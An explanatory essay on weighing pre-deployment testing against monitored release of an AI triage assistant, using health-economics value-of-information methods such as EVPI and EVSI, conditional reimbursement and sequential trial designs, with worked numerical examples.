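# How much to test an AI system before releasing it under monitoring

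## The choice between more testing and monitored release

An organisation that builds, buys or regulates an AI system rarely knows how well the system will work until people use it. It can reduce this uncertainty through pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing the system before its intended users have access. It can also learn through monitored release, in which it lets people use the system, collects data under a plan made in advance, and repairs, restricts or withdraws the system if the results are bad. Testing takes time, while monitored release exposes people to any problems the tests missed. Health economists have worked for about two decades on the closely related problem of whether to pay for a promising treatment before the evidence on it is complete.

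In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a supplier offers an AI triage assistant to a hospital group with three emergency departments and about 180,000 visits a year. The assistant reads the details nurses record when a patient arrives and recommends how urgently a clinician should see that patient. It did well in trials on past records. The board can test it for three more months, release it in all three departments under monitoring, start with one department, or turn it down.

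Good results on past records are common for such tools. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.874. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They concluded that a figure like this does not establish that a tool is ready for clinical use. Past records can also leave out important groups of patients. The evaluation in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) used 10,030 emergency visits, all of which ended in hospital admission, and only 43 had either of the two least urgent ratings. Such a sample can show very little about how a tool handles minor problems such as a sprained ankle.

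### The four options and their costs

The most informative use of three more months is probably a silent trial. The assistant runs on real patients as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its output, so it cannot affect care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ran in Toronto from August to December 2020. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on old records to 0.50 on new patients, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney as obstructed. Much of the drop occurred because the team had trained the model on JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team converted them, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached about 0.91 on a further set of patients. The fault harmed no children because clinicians had not acted on the output.

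*High Time for Pathology AI* notes, though, that a silent trial can check accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases but cannot directly show whether a tool saves staff time or changes their decisions. If the board's main worry is that tired nurses will defer to the assistant when it is wrong, three months of silent running will do little to resolve it. The board also has no standard trial design to adopt. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes huge variation in how these trials are run and a lack of clear guidance.

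More testing also delays any benefit to patients, so it is not automatically the cautious choice. Ashour and El-Banna projected that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. The group sees about 45,000 patients in three months. If the assistant is as good as projected, waiting that long would mean missing about 54 to 171 critical illnesses that it would have caught, and avoiding about 200 to 540 needless escalations. These figures are projections from assumptions, not observed outcomes.

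Monitored release across all three departments removes the delay but exposes all 45,000 patients in the first quarter. A patient foundation took this route with jAImes, a chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease, releasing it to the public after six months of informal expert testing and no formal validation study. Evaluators assessed every conversation from the first day onward, but only in retrospect. Expert reviewers confirmed a limited number of critical events, and one explicitly suicidal conversation failed to trigger the emergency protocol. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* states that "no monitoring result can retroactively remove that exposure."

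Monitoring also costs money before the assistant sees its first patient. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure and failures may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the start. The hospital group therefore needs to record, from the first day, which patients the assistant assessed, what it recommended, what the nurse did, and what happened to each patient. If the board turns the assistant on and leaves data collection for later, it is releasing the assistant without monitoring.

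Staged release is monitored release that begins with few users or uses and widens only after a further decision. Starting in one department of average size would cut first-quarter exposure to about 15,000 patients, but it would also produce evidence more slowly. A failure that occurs once in 30,000 visits has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 15,000. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the North Carolina institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures the nurses' workload. A board deciding whether to widen a release like this would also want to know whether callers got the right advice.

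Refusing the assistant avoids the purchase cost and exposes nobody to the assistant. But patients still go through the current triage, which misses some emergencies, and the group learns nothing more unless somebody else runs the study.

### Net benefit and the two mistakes

The board needs a common measure to compare these options. Net benefit is the benefits of using the system minus its costs and harms, all in one unit and compared with not using it, so refusal scores zero. *Coverage with evidence development, only in research, risk sharing or patient access* (Walker, Sculpher and colleagues, 2012) gives a simple example from health care. Its unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is during it. Suppose a treatment gives each patient two extra QALYs, and every £20,000 that a health service spends on it displaces care worth one QALY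 to somebody else. The treatment works equally well at any price, but its net benefit is one QALY at £20,000, zero at £40,000 and minus one at £60,000, where it does more harm than good overall.

A triage assistant is harder to score because it can rate a case as either too urgent or not urgent enough. Across the studies in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, tools rated between 2 and 17.2 per cent of cases as less urgent than they were, and between 8 and 29 per cent as more urgent. So the board has to say how many extra false alarms it would accept to catch one more emergency. In Ashour and El-Banna's projections, that number ranges from about one to ten.

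The cost of delaying release also depends on whose costs are counted. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) covers an AI triage tool that one American health system introduced at three emergency departments, one after another, between May 2021 and April 2023. Revenue was $15.4 million higher in the 180 days after each introduction than in the 180 days before. The net gain was $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, as a hospital manager would assume, but $0.9 million if each extra visit costs as much as the average visit, the usual assumption in public policy. A three-month delay would therefore cost a similar group of departments either $6.3 million or about $450,000. Both estimates assume that the tool caused the whole change, which a before-and-after comparison cannot establish, and some of the researchers work for the diagnostics companies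 Danaher and Radiometer.

The board does not know what the net benefit will be. Its prior probability is the chance it gives, before seeing the next piece of evidence, that the assistant would do more good than harm. This prior should reflect how similar tools have performed as well as how this one did on old records. After a case like the Toronto one, it should be lower than one might infer from an AUC of 0.87.

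With a prior in hand, the board can make two kinds of mistake: releasing a bad system or withholding a good one. Call the probability that the assistant is good p, the gain from using a good one G, and the loss from using a bad one L. If the board had to decide today, once and for all, it should release when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

If a bad assistant would cause three times as much harm over the life of the contract as a good one would bring benefit, the board needs to be more than 75 per cent confident that the assistant is good before releasing it. Suppose, however, that monitoring would expose a bad assistant a quarter of the way through the contract and the board would then withdraw it. If harm builds up evenly and stops at withdrawal, the total harm falls to a quarter and the required confidence drops to about 43 per cent. The lower threshold applies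 only if the board would actually withdraw a bad assistant. If it would be too reluctant to do so, it still needs to be more than 75 per cent confident before release.

Two outcomes are a simplification. With a range of possible outcomes, the board should look at the average, which can favour a system that will probably disappoint. In one of Walker and colleagues' examples, a new treatment has four equally likely outcomes. It is better than the old one by five QALYs in one case and worse by one QALY in the other three, so it is half a QALY better on average even though it will probably be the wrong choice.

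People notice the harm from releasing a bad system much more than the harm from rejecting a good one. There may be an inquiry if the assistant wrongly sends a patient to the back of the queue, but when a nurse misses a patient whom the rejected assistant would have caught, it looks like ordinary bad luck. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two errors in tests for dangerous AI capabilities. A test that misses a danger can lead to a risky decision, while an overly strict test can restrict a useful model for no reason and lose credibility.

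### Why certainty is the wrong target

However long the board tests, it will never be sure that no failures remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) starts from the point that developers may be unable to observe every possible failure before release. At some stage they have to decide that the chance of meeting a new one is small enough. How small depends on how much harm a failure would do and on what is lost by delaying release.

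More testing is worthwhile if the results could change the decision, and by enough to justify the testing. Suppose the board needs 75 per cent confidence to release the assistant and has 90. If the worst plausible result of a silent trial would lower that to 80, the board will release the assistant either way, and the trial will only delay the release. If a bad result would lower it to 30, the trial may be well worth running. A system with a promising average and a wide spread of outcomes can therefore deserve more testing than one that looks worse but is better understood. Economists quantify the value of further evidence using the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the average gain from deciding with all uncertainty removed, and the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the average gain from one particular imperfect study.

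Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it. The hospital board could write down on one page which results would lead it to release the assistant, which would lead it to refuse, and who will make the call. If nobody can name a result that would change the plan, the board should not spend money on the test.

### Conditional reimbursement

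In most health systems, a public body or an insurer pays for much of the care, and this payer decides whether each new drug is worth its price to the people it covers. A regulator has usually already judged the drug safe and effective enough to sell. The payer often has to decide early, using evidence that the manufacturer gathered for the regulator. That evidence may include little about long-term effects or how the drug compares with existing treatments.

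For a long time, payers could only agree or refuse to cover a treatment. Conditional reimbursement, also called coverage with evidence development (CED), lets them cover it on condition that somebody gathers more evidence. Some schemes pay only for patients who take part in a study ("only in research", OIR), and others pay for all eligible patients while a study runs ("approval with research", AWR). The payer funds the treatment, and the payer, the manufacturer or a third party may fund the study.

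Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has published rules for its version. *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, calls for a written schedule of milestones and a full protocol before a study starts. The study should measure outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival or quality of life. A laboratory value is acceptable only if earlier research has shown that it predicts those outcomes. Participants should resemble Medicare's patients, whom manufacturers' trials have often under-represented. The sponsors and the agency agree in advance on what would count as success, and the sponsors report the results within 12 months of the study's main completion date.

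At the end, the payer is supposed to review the evidence and cover the treatment without the condition, change the terms, or stop paying. CMS says the condition should not last indefinitely, and it plans to re-examine the evidence on a date tied to a study's completion or to other available evidence. A late study can therefore delay the decision, although the agency may reopen a case at any time.

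Two British cases illustrate the range of options between more testing and monitored release. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund, at first rejected keyhole surgery for bowel cancer except within a clinical trial already under way. It approved the operation after the trial's results came out. For a group of multiple sclerosis drugs, the NHS paid from the start on condition that researchers followed a cohort of patients for ten years. The agreement allowed price changes every two years to keep the cost of each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained at or below £36,000.

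### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it may fail

The hospital board's position is close to that of a payer. Both face early evidence and pressure for access, and in both fields somebody can, in principle, revisit the decision once better evidence arrives. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that evaluated AI tools for emergency departments. Eight had tested the tool live or on new patients, and seven had relied on past records alone. Walker and colleagues list patients, lobby groups, politicians and manufacturers among those who push payers to decide sooner, and ICT&Health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) describes hospitals adopting AI faster than anyone evaluates it. Consumer products can move faster still. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026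 and it reached millions of users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* then found that it rated 52 per cent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. The test used scenarios written by clinicians, so the rate among real users may differ, but a buyer would want such a finding before the launch.

The comparison is weaker on prior safety checks. A payer normally acts after a regulator has checked the product for safety, and CMS states that its scheme does not replace that check. Some AI systems reach the public without an equivalent check, as jAImes did, so monitoring also has to serve as the safety check.

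A drug also stays the same, whereas a developer can update an AI model every few weeks. Even an unchanged model can fail when its surroundings change, as the Toronto team found with its image files. Evidence from the first year of a monitored release may therefore describe a system that no longer exists by the third. Being able to change a model is also an advantage, because the Toronto team could repair its model and test it again, which isn't possible with a drug.

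A triage assistant also differs from a drug in that it can harm people who don't use it, whereas most of a drug's side effects fall on the person who takes it. Triage puts patients in a queue, so when the assistant wrongly moves one patient up, it moves another back, possibly one it never assessed. A study that followed only the assistant's own patients, as a drug study would, could miss this harm completely.

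Withdrawing a system can be easy or impossible, depending on how it was released. A supplier that runs the assistant on its own servers can switch it off at every hospital within the hour. But if a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone may have copied them, and the developer cannot recall the copies, though it can still use what it learns from monitoring to guide the next release.

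Even where an AI system is easy to switch off, there is little evidence of how often anyone does so. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership, feedback channels and decommissioning rules, but limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Health payers have been promising later reviews for much longer, and there are records of what happened when those reviews came due.

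## What further evidence is worth before a decision

A later review matters most when the first decision was a mistake, so before relying on one, the hospital board should ask how much evidence gathered now would be worth. In 1961, the Harvard decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out how to calculate this. Health economists later used their method to judge which treatments a health service should fund and which it should study further.

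### Why statistical significance should not settle adoption

Medical researchers usually ask whether the difference between two treatments is statistically significant, meaning that one this large would rarely appear by chance if the treatments were equally good. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that such tests should not decide which treatment a health service adopts. The service has to use one or the other, so keeping the old treatment because the evidence for the new one falls short of significance is still a choice, and patients lose out if the new one is better. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) summarises the argument as saying that the service should treat wrongly switching and wrongly keeping the old treatment as equal mistakes, and pick the option with the higher average net benefit, regardless of which is current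 practice.

Suppose a study estimates that the triage assistant gains £4 million a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of £2 million to a gain of £10 million. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, and a board that insists on significance will reject the assistant. But if the board has no other evidence, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the assistant does more good than harm, and rejecting it costs £4 million a year on average.

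The same problem arises with the statistical models that doctors use to predict a patient's risk. *Decision curve analysis* warns that demanding a statistically significant net benefit could require samples in the millions and would delay the use of models that help patients.

Uncertainty still matters because it determines whether to keep investigating. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, an account of research there by Claxton and others, separates whether to approve a technology on existing evidence from whether more evidence would be worth its cost. York wrote the account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, which it credits with shaping NICE's 2008 methods guide, where this kind of analysis was recommended. Later researchers at York added that adopting whatever looks best on average can be a mistake if doing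 so hinders further research or incurs costs that can't be recovered by withdrawing the technology.

### What certainty would be worth

Walker and colleagues show how to calculate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) using their example of a new treatment that is better on average but probably the wrong choice. The table gives the net benefit, in QALYs, of the new treatment (B) and the existing one (A) in each of four equally likely states of the world.

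| State | Treatment A | Treatment B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | B: 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | A: 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | A: 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | A: 4 |
| Average | 7 | 7.5 | 8.25 |

A payer who must choose today should choose B, because its average is higher by 0.5 QALYs. A payer who could find out the true state first would choose B in state 1 and A in the others, for an average of 8.25. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 8.25 − 7.5 = 0.75 QALYs. This gain comes from the three states in which B yields one QALY less than A (¾ × 1 = 0.75). In this example, learning the true state adds more expected QALYs than switching from A to B does (0.75 versus 0.5).

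The general formula is:

EVPI = E[max NB(d, θ)] − max E[NB(d, θ)]

Here NB is net benefit, d is the decision and θ is the true state of the world. E means the average over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and max means taking the best available decision. The terms differ only in the order of these two operations. In the first term the payer learns the true state before choosing, while in the second it chooses without knowing the true state.

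### The triage assistant, worked through

Suppose the hospital board converts all benefits and harms into money. A good assistant gains £10 million a year compared with current triage, a bad one loses £20 million, and the board puts the chance that the assistant is bad at 0.2. Releasing it is then worth, on average,

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = £4 million a year.

Releasing the assistant is worth £4 million a year on average and refusing it is worth zero, so a board that had to decide today should release it. If the board could first learn whether the assistant is good, it would release only a good one and gain 0.8 × £10 million = £8 million a year on average. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, £4 million a year.

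Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, derive a shortcut for choices with two states and two actions. They use it to work out when a patent examiner or medical reviewer should stop reading search results. With refusal worth zero, and with p, G and L standing as before for the chance that the assistant is good, the gain from a good one and the loss from a bad one, their formula becomes:

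EVPI = the smaller of p × G and (1 − p) × L

For the assistant, perfect information is worth the smaller of 8 and 4. Without it, the board risks harm from a bad assistant if it releases, or losing the benefit of a good one if it refuses. Perfect information removes whichever risk the board would have taken.

No real test provides perfect information, so the board also needs the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for the test it is considering. Suppose a three-month test flags 80 per cent of bad assistants but also 10 per cent of good ones. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

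| | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Flagged by the test | 0.08 | 0.16 |

An assistant that passes has about a 5 per cent chance of being bad (0.04 out of 0.76), so the board should release it. One that the test flags has a 67 per cent chance of being bad, so the board should refuse it. This plan is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = £6.4 million a year. That is £2.4 million more than releasing without a test, so the EVSI is £2.4 million a year. Perfect information would be worth £1.6 million a year more than the test. Half of that gap comes from good assistants that the board refuses and half from bad ones that it releases.

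The formula for EVSI differs from the one for EVPI only in its first term:

EVSI = E[max E(NB(d, θ) | x)] − max E[NB(d, θ)]

The new symbol, x, is the study's result. The board sees x, revises its probabilities and chooses the option that now looks best. The outer average covers all the results the study might produce.

The board also has to pay for the test and wait for it. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) defines the expected net benefit of sampling as the EVSI minus the cost of getting the information. Suppose the test costs £1 million and the assistant will be obsolete three years from today, whenever the board releases it. Immediate release is worth £4 million a year for three years, or £12 million. Testing first leaves two and three-quarter years of use at £6.4 million a year, which is worth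 £17.6 million, or £16.6 million after paying for the test. The board should test first, because that is worth £4.6 million more on average. This comparison leaves out monitored release, which would also produce information while patients used the assistant.

### Scale, useful life and delay

A study costs roughly the same whether its results affect a thousand decisions or a million, so its value depends heavily on how widely people will use the system. In an ovarian cancer example from *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca*, uncertainty about a diagnostic model leads to at most three missed cases a year if doctors make 1,000 decisions, and at most 30 if they make 10,000. In *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention*, the expected value of perfect information about a programme for new university students was £39 a person, or £18.3 million across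 the 464,891 people who started university in Britain in 2012.

Testing the triage assistant breaks even at about 18 per cent of the original scale, or 32,000 visits a year. A hospital with 30,000 visits that had to pay the full £1 million would do slightly better by releasing the assistant untested. But six such hospitals have as many visits as the original group, and together they would gain £4.6 million from a shared test, provided that the assistant works equally well in all of them. If each decides alone, none will run the test. A supplier, regulator or national health service therefore has a good reason to pay for tests that no single buyer would fund.

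Useful life has a similar effect. If the assistant would be obsolete in 13 months, the gain from testing would only just make up for the fee and the delay, and with a shorter life immediate release would be better. If the developer often updates the system, the relevant period is how long the evidence remains informative. That could be much shorter than the life of the product, but a test result that still applies after several updates keeps its value through all of them.

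Delay reduces the value of a study because patients who arrive before it reports cannot benefit from it. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) recommends weighing the time that research takes against its value to future patients when choosing a study design. In the triage example, the same test at the same price would be worth running if it took up to about eleven and a half months. A more accurate test can still be worth less overall if it is slower. Suppose a nine-month study would catch 95 per cent of bad assistants, wrongly flag only 5 per cent of good ones and cost £3 million. Testing first would then be worth about £13.7 million, more than immediate release but £2.9 million less than the quicker, less accurate test.

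Healthcare payers face a similar choice when a drug company applies for funding while its trial is still running. Vervaart's *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes a method for working out whether to decide using the early survival figures or wait for more complete ones.

### When a test is worth nothing

Whether a test can change the decision depends on how likely the board thinks it is, before testing, that the assistant is bad. The table varies only this probability in the triage example and gives amounts in millions of pounds. The last column compares testing first with the better of immediate release and refusal.

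| Chance of bad | Best choice without a test | EVPI per year | EVSI per year | Gain from testing first, over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | 0.4 | 0 | −3.4 |
| 10% | Release | 2.0 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| 20% | Release | 4.0 | 2.4 | +4.6 |
| 33% | Either | 6.7 | 4.7 | +11.8 |
| 50% | Refuse | 5.0 | 2.5 | +5.9 |
| 80% | Refuse | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

If the chance of a bad assistant is 2 per cent, perfect information would still be worth £400,000 a year, but this test is worthless. Bad assistants would be so rare that most failed tests would be false alarms, so the board should release the assistant even after a bad result. At 80 per cent the test is also worthless, because the assistant would be too risky to release even if it passed. The test can change the decision only if the chance of a bad assistant is between about 6 and 69 per cent. A high EVPI is therefore never enough to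 justify a study, though a low one can rule a study out, since no test can be worth more than perfect information.

A test may also address the wrong uncertainty. To compare uncertainties, analysts use the expected value of partial perfect information, which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines as the most that research on a single unknown could be worth. Suppose the 20 per cent chance of a bad assistant consists of a 15 per cent chance that it misjudges older patients and a 5 per cent chance that nurses defer to it too readily. A silent trial could help only with the first question, which would be worth up to £3 million a year to resolve. Resolving the second would be worth up to £1 million a year.

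*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies choosing which AI projects to try out. A silent run reveals errors but not business value, so its EVSI on the question of value is zero. A company may still fund one to learn about risk, but must state that reason. The paper advises against running a pilot whose EVSI is below its cost unless someone has stated another reason for it.

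More frequent testing adds little if a company can't keep up with the repairs. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) starts from the principle that evaluation has value only through the repairs that depend on it. It examines a company whose evaluators reported on an AI agent every two weeks, but which changed the agent in production only three times during the study. This suggests that the company had enough information but too little capacity for repairs, although bundling many fixes into each update would produce the same pattern.

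### Deciding when to stop

So far the board has chosen one test in advance. It could instead look at results as they arrive and decide each time whether to continue. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives a rule for doctors that says to order another test only when it should reduce the expected loss from a wrong decision by more than the test costs. Under this rule, testing may stop well before or well after an estimate reaches a chosen level of precision.

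With these numbers, one test of the triage assistant is enough, whatever the result. Suppose a second test would be equally accurate and make independent errors. If the assistant passed the first test, the chance that it is bad is now about 5 per cent. This is below the 6 per cent at which a flag would change the decision, so the second test is worth nothing and the board should release the assistant. If the first test flagged the assistant, a second could reverse the decision not to release it. But with only two and a half years of use left, the expected gain would be about £0.8 million, less than the £1 million fee, so the board should reject the assistant without a second test.

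However, a rule that values only the next observation can go wrong, because one more patient will almost never change a decision, although a thousand more might. *HB-PVI* (2026) used such a rule to decide whether to collect labelled examples from 47 people to personalise a system that recognises human activities. At the paper's main cost setting, the value of one further label was exactly zero in all 470 decisions, so the policy collected none. Collecting none may have been right, but the rule could not show whether a batch of 50 labels would have been worth collecting.

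The full solution works backwards from the last possible moment, when the only choice left is whether to adopt. At each earlier step, the decision-maker compares stopping immediately with paying for one more result and then choosing the best option. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) shows that for yes-or-no outcomes this produces an exact table of when to stop. Conventional significance tests need a correction for repeated looks at the data, but this approach does not.

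*A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) extends the method to trials in which each patient's outcome takes time to appear. Researchers recruit patients in pairs, one for each treatment. At first they recruit without seeing any outcomes. Once outcomes begin to arrive, they update the average estimated benefit after each one and compare it with a boundary calculated before the trial. If the estimate crosses the boundary, they stop recruiting, wait for the outcomes of patients already treated, and then choose a treatment. The boundary depends on the cost of recruitment, the cost of switching treatments and the number of future patients the decision will affect.

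The starting estimate also determines what kind of trial to run. If it strongly favours either treatment, it is best to run no trial. If it moderately favours one, it is better to run a trial with a sample size fixed in advance, and if the evidence is nearly balanced, a sequential trial is best. In simulations by Chick and colleagues, always recruiting the maximum number of patients led to the right treatment most often, but it was worse value than the sequential design because the extra correct decisions cost more than they were worth.

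Flight and colleagues applied this approach retrospectively to three British trials. In a trial of surgery for broken shoulders, which Forster, Brealey and colleagues (2021) had re-analysed in *Cost-effective clinical trial design*, it would have cut the expected sample by 42 per cent and the cost of the trial by 15 per cent. In a trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke, it would have increased the sample by 75 per cent and more than doubled the cost, from £1.22 million to £2.66 million, but the extra spending would have been worthwhile because it raised the expected net benefit from £102 million to £108.8 million. In a trial of a drug for arthritis of the hand, it would have increased the sample by 40 per cent and the net benefit by only 0.19 per cent.

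These results come from resampling data from finished trials, so they show what the method recommends but not how well a research team could follow it. The gain was also below 1 per cent in two of the three cases. The arthritis analysis, *The performance of a Bayesian value-based sequential clinical trial design*, was only the second published application of the model to trial data.

### Validating clinical prediction models

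The use of these methods that most resembles AI testing is validating clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from facts such as age and blood pressure. A model that works in one population may fail in another, so researchers check it on new patients before doctors rely on it. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the value of a check of a given size.

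Net benefit is the number of patients whom a model correctly identifies as high-risk, minus a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on the risk at which a doctor would start treatment. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 2 per cent is in effect willing to treat 49 people unnecessarily to reach one who needs it, so each false alarm counts as one forty-ninth of a true positive. The alternatives to using the model are treating everyone and treating no one.

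To calculate the EVSI, a computer first uses the current evidence to draw possible true values for how common the outcome is, what share of patients with the outcome the model catches, and what share of other patients it correctly does not flag. It then simulates a validation study under those values, adds the simulated results to the existing evidence and picks the strategy that now looks best. Finally, it records that strategy's net benefit under the values drawn at the start. The average over many repetitions is the net benefit of deciding after the study. Subtracting the net benefit of deciding today gives the EVSI.

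Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They assumed that the only evidence of its performance in the United States came from 500 patients, 43 of whom had died. If treatment started at a 2 per cent risk, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) would be about 1,000 additional true positives a year across the country's roughly 800,000 heart attacks. A study of 1,000 patients would capture about four-fifths of that, and going beyond 4,000 patients would add little. If treatment started at a 5 or 10 per cent risk, the EVPI was zero. At those thresholds the model was so clearly the best choice that no validation study would have been worth running, even though its exact accuracy was uncertain.

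These figures are rough. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022), an earlier analysis by the same group with a similar setup, put the value of perfect information at 400 true positives a year, less than half the later figure. Benefits measured in true positives also make it hard to set a budget, because someone has to put a price on a true positive before comparing a study's benefit with its cost.

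A more serious limitation for AI is that the method covers only sampling uncertainty, the error that comes from studying a limited number of patients. It assumes that the study's patients and measurements match those in everyday use. A change of image format caused problems for the Toronto kidney model, and no calculation based on the size of the old sample would have shown the need to check for it.

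### Where the probabilities come from

The 20 per cent chance of a bad assistant is the least well-supported number in the triage example. No register shows what share of triage assistants turned out to be harmful, and a supplier's estimate is likely to be lower than a nursing union's. A bad prior can also prevent the testing that could correct it. A board that puts the chance at 2 per cent will see no reason to test, and without monitoring it may never learn that it was wrong. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) found something like this in simulations of an organisation deciding how many results to audit. The performance of a rule based on EVSI depended strongly on the prior, and without any initial feedback the rule could stop collecting information.

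Analysts can at least base a prior on evidence. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest using a pilot study or previous validations, and giving previous validations less weight if the patients were different. They also describe asking experts how large a sample their opinion is worth. If an expert thinks that 30 per cent of patients have a condition, and is about as confident as data on ten patients would justify, that opinion counts the same as observing three cases in ten patients. This makes it harder to present a guess as if it were based on a thousand observations.

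The board may not need a precise estimate of the chance that the assistant is bad. With the other numbers fixed, testing first is the best of the three choices whenever that chance is between about 12 and 66 per cent. A supplier who puts it at 15 per cent and a union that puts it at 50 should therefore agree to run the test, even though they disagree about what to do without one. The board can vary the accuracy of the test in the same way. At a 20 per cent chance of a bad assistant, testing first remains worthwhile as long as the test catches at least 38 per cent of bad ones. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes a more systematic version, which ranks each uncertain input by how much learning its value would improve the decision. A very uncertain input can still rank low if no plausible value would change the choice.

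Regulators have another reason to distrust priors, since companies may choose ones that favor their products. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) describes a compromise in which designers adjust the prior and the stopping thresholds until the design has acceptable error rates across a range of plausible scenarios. A regulator can then approve the design without having to agree with the prior.

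A board that doesn't state a prior still acts on one. If it releases the assistant untested, it is acting as though the chance of a bad one were below 12 per cent, and if it refuses outright, as though the chance were above 66 per cent. If the true figure is 20 per cent, releasing untested costs £4.6 million more on average than testing first, and refusing costs £16.6 million more. An estimate of 20 per cent may well be wrong, but stating it lets colleagues challenge it before the decision.

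### Failures that the model leaves out

The calculation covers only the possibilities that someone thought to include. Suppose the test can't detect half the ways the assistant could be bad, just as a silent trial can't detect overreliance by nurses. It would flag those cases only as often as it wrongly flags good assistants, so its overall detection rate would fall from 80 to 45 per cent. The value of testing first would then fall from £16.6 million to £12.75 million, barely more than that of immediate release. A board that didn't know about the blind spot would greatly overestimate the benefit of testing first.

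Rare disasters are an even bigger problem for averages. A 2 per cent chance of a single failure costing £600 million would cancel the £12 million expected from immediate release. If the board leaves that possibility out, the calculation will favour release, and the result won't show that anything is missing.

The EVPI also limits only the value of resolving uncertainties that the decision model includes. The Toronto silent trial was valuable largely because it exposed a fault that nobody had listed in advance. This is a reason to allow some exploratory testing that a strict EVSI calculation would reject, but it cannot justify unlimited testing, because one can always imagine another undiscovered fault.

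The board can include a state called "bad for some reason we have not thought of", assume the planned test will miss it, and check how probable it would have to be to change the decision. The answer will be crude, but a board that relied on significance tests or its members' instincts would also be surprised by an unlisted failure, and it could not use either method to work out how probable such a failure must be to change the decision.

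### Who gains and who loses

Net benefit is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, so a decision with the highest net benefit can still be bad for particular people. During a three-month test of the triage assistant, patients miss out on an expected £1 million of benefit, while later patients gain £6.6 million from the better decision. Walker and colleagues describe a similar conflict in their table of treatments A and B. Immediate access to B gives current patients an average of 0.5 QALYs each, while the evidence could be worth up to 0.75 QALYs to each future patient. Withholding B may be best overall, but the patients who go without it are not the ones who benefit from the research. Claxton and colleagues had two ethics advisers on their project and devoted a separate section to social value judgements.

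The average can also conceal harm to one group. Suppose a "good" assistant gains £12 million a year for most patients but loses £2 million for those who speak little English, because it misreads their descriptions of symptoms. The total is still £10 million, so the assistant counts as a success. Calculating the figures separately for each group would reveal the problem and could lead to a better option. If the hospitals can switch the assistant off for those patients without affecting anyone else, the total rises to £12 million. If they can't, the board has to decide whether to accept harm to one group for the benefit of others, and it can't settle that question by collecting a larger sample.

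The value of information also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. A supplier that receives a fixed fee while the assistant is in use, and bears none of the harm it causes, earns the same whether the assistant is good or bad. The supplier's own EVPI is therefore zero, and a three-month test costs it three months of fees. Concern for its reputation may make it more careful, but the board should still calculate the value of testing from the patients' and hospitals' gains and losses before it lets the supplier decide how much testing is enough.

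## What tests before release can show about an AI system

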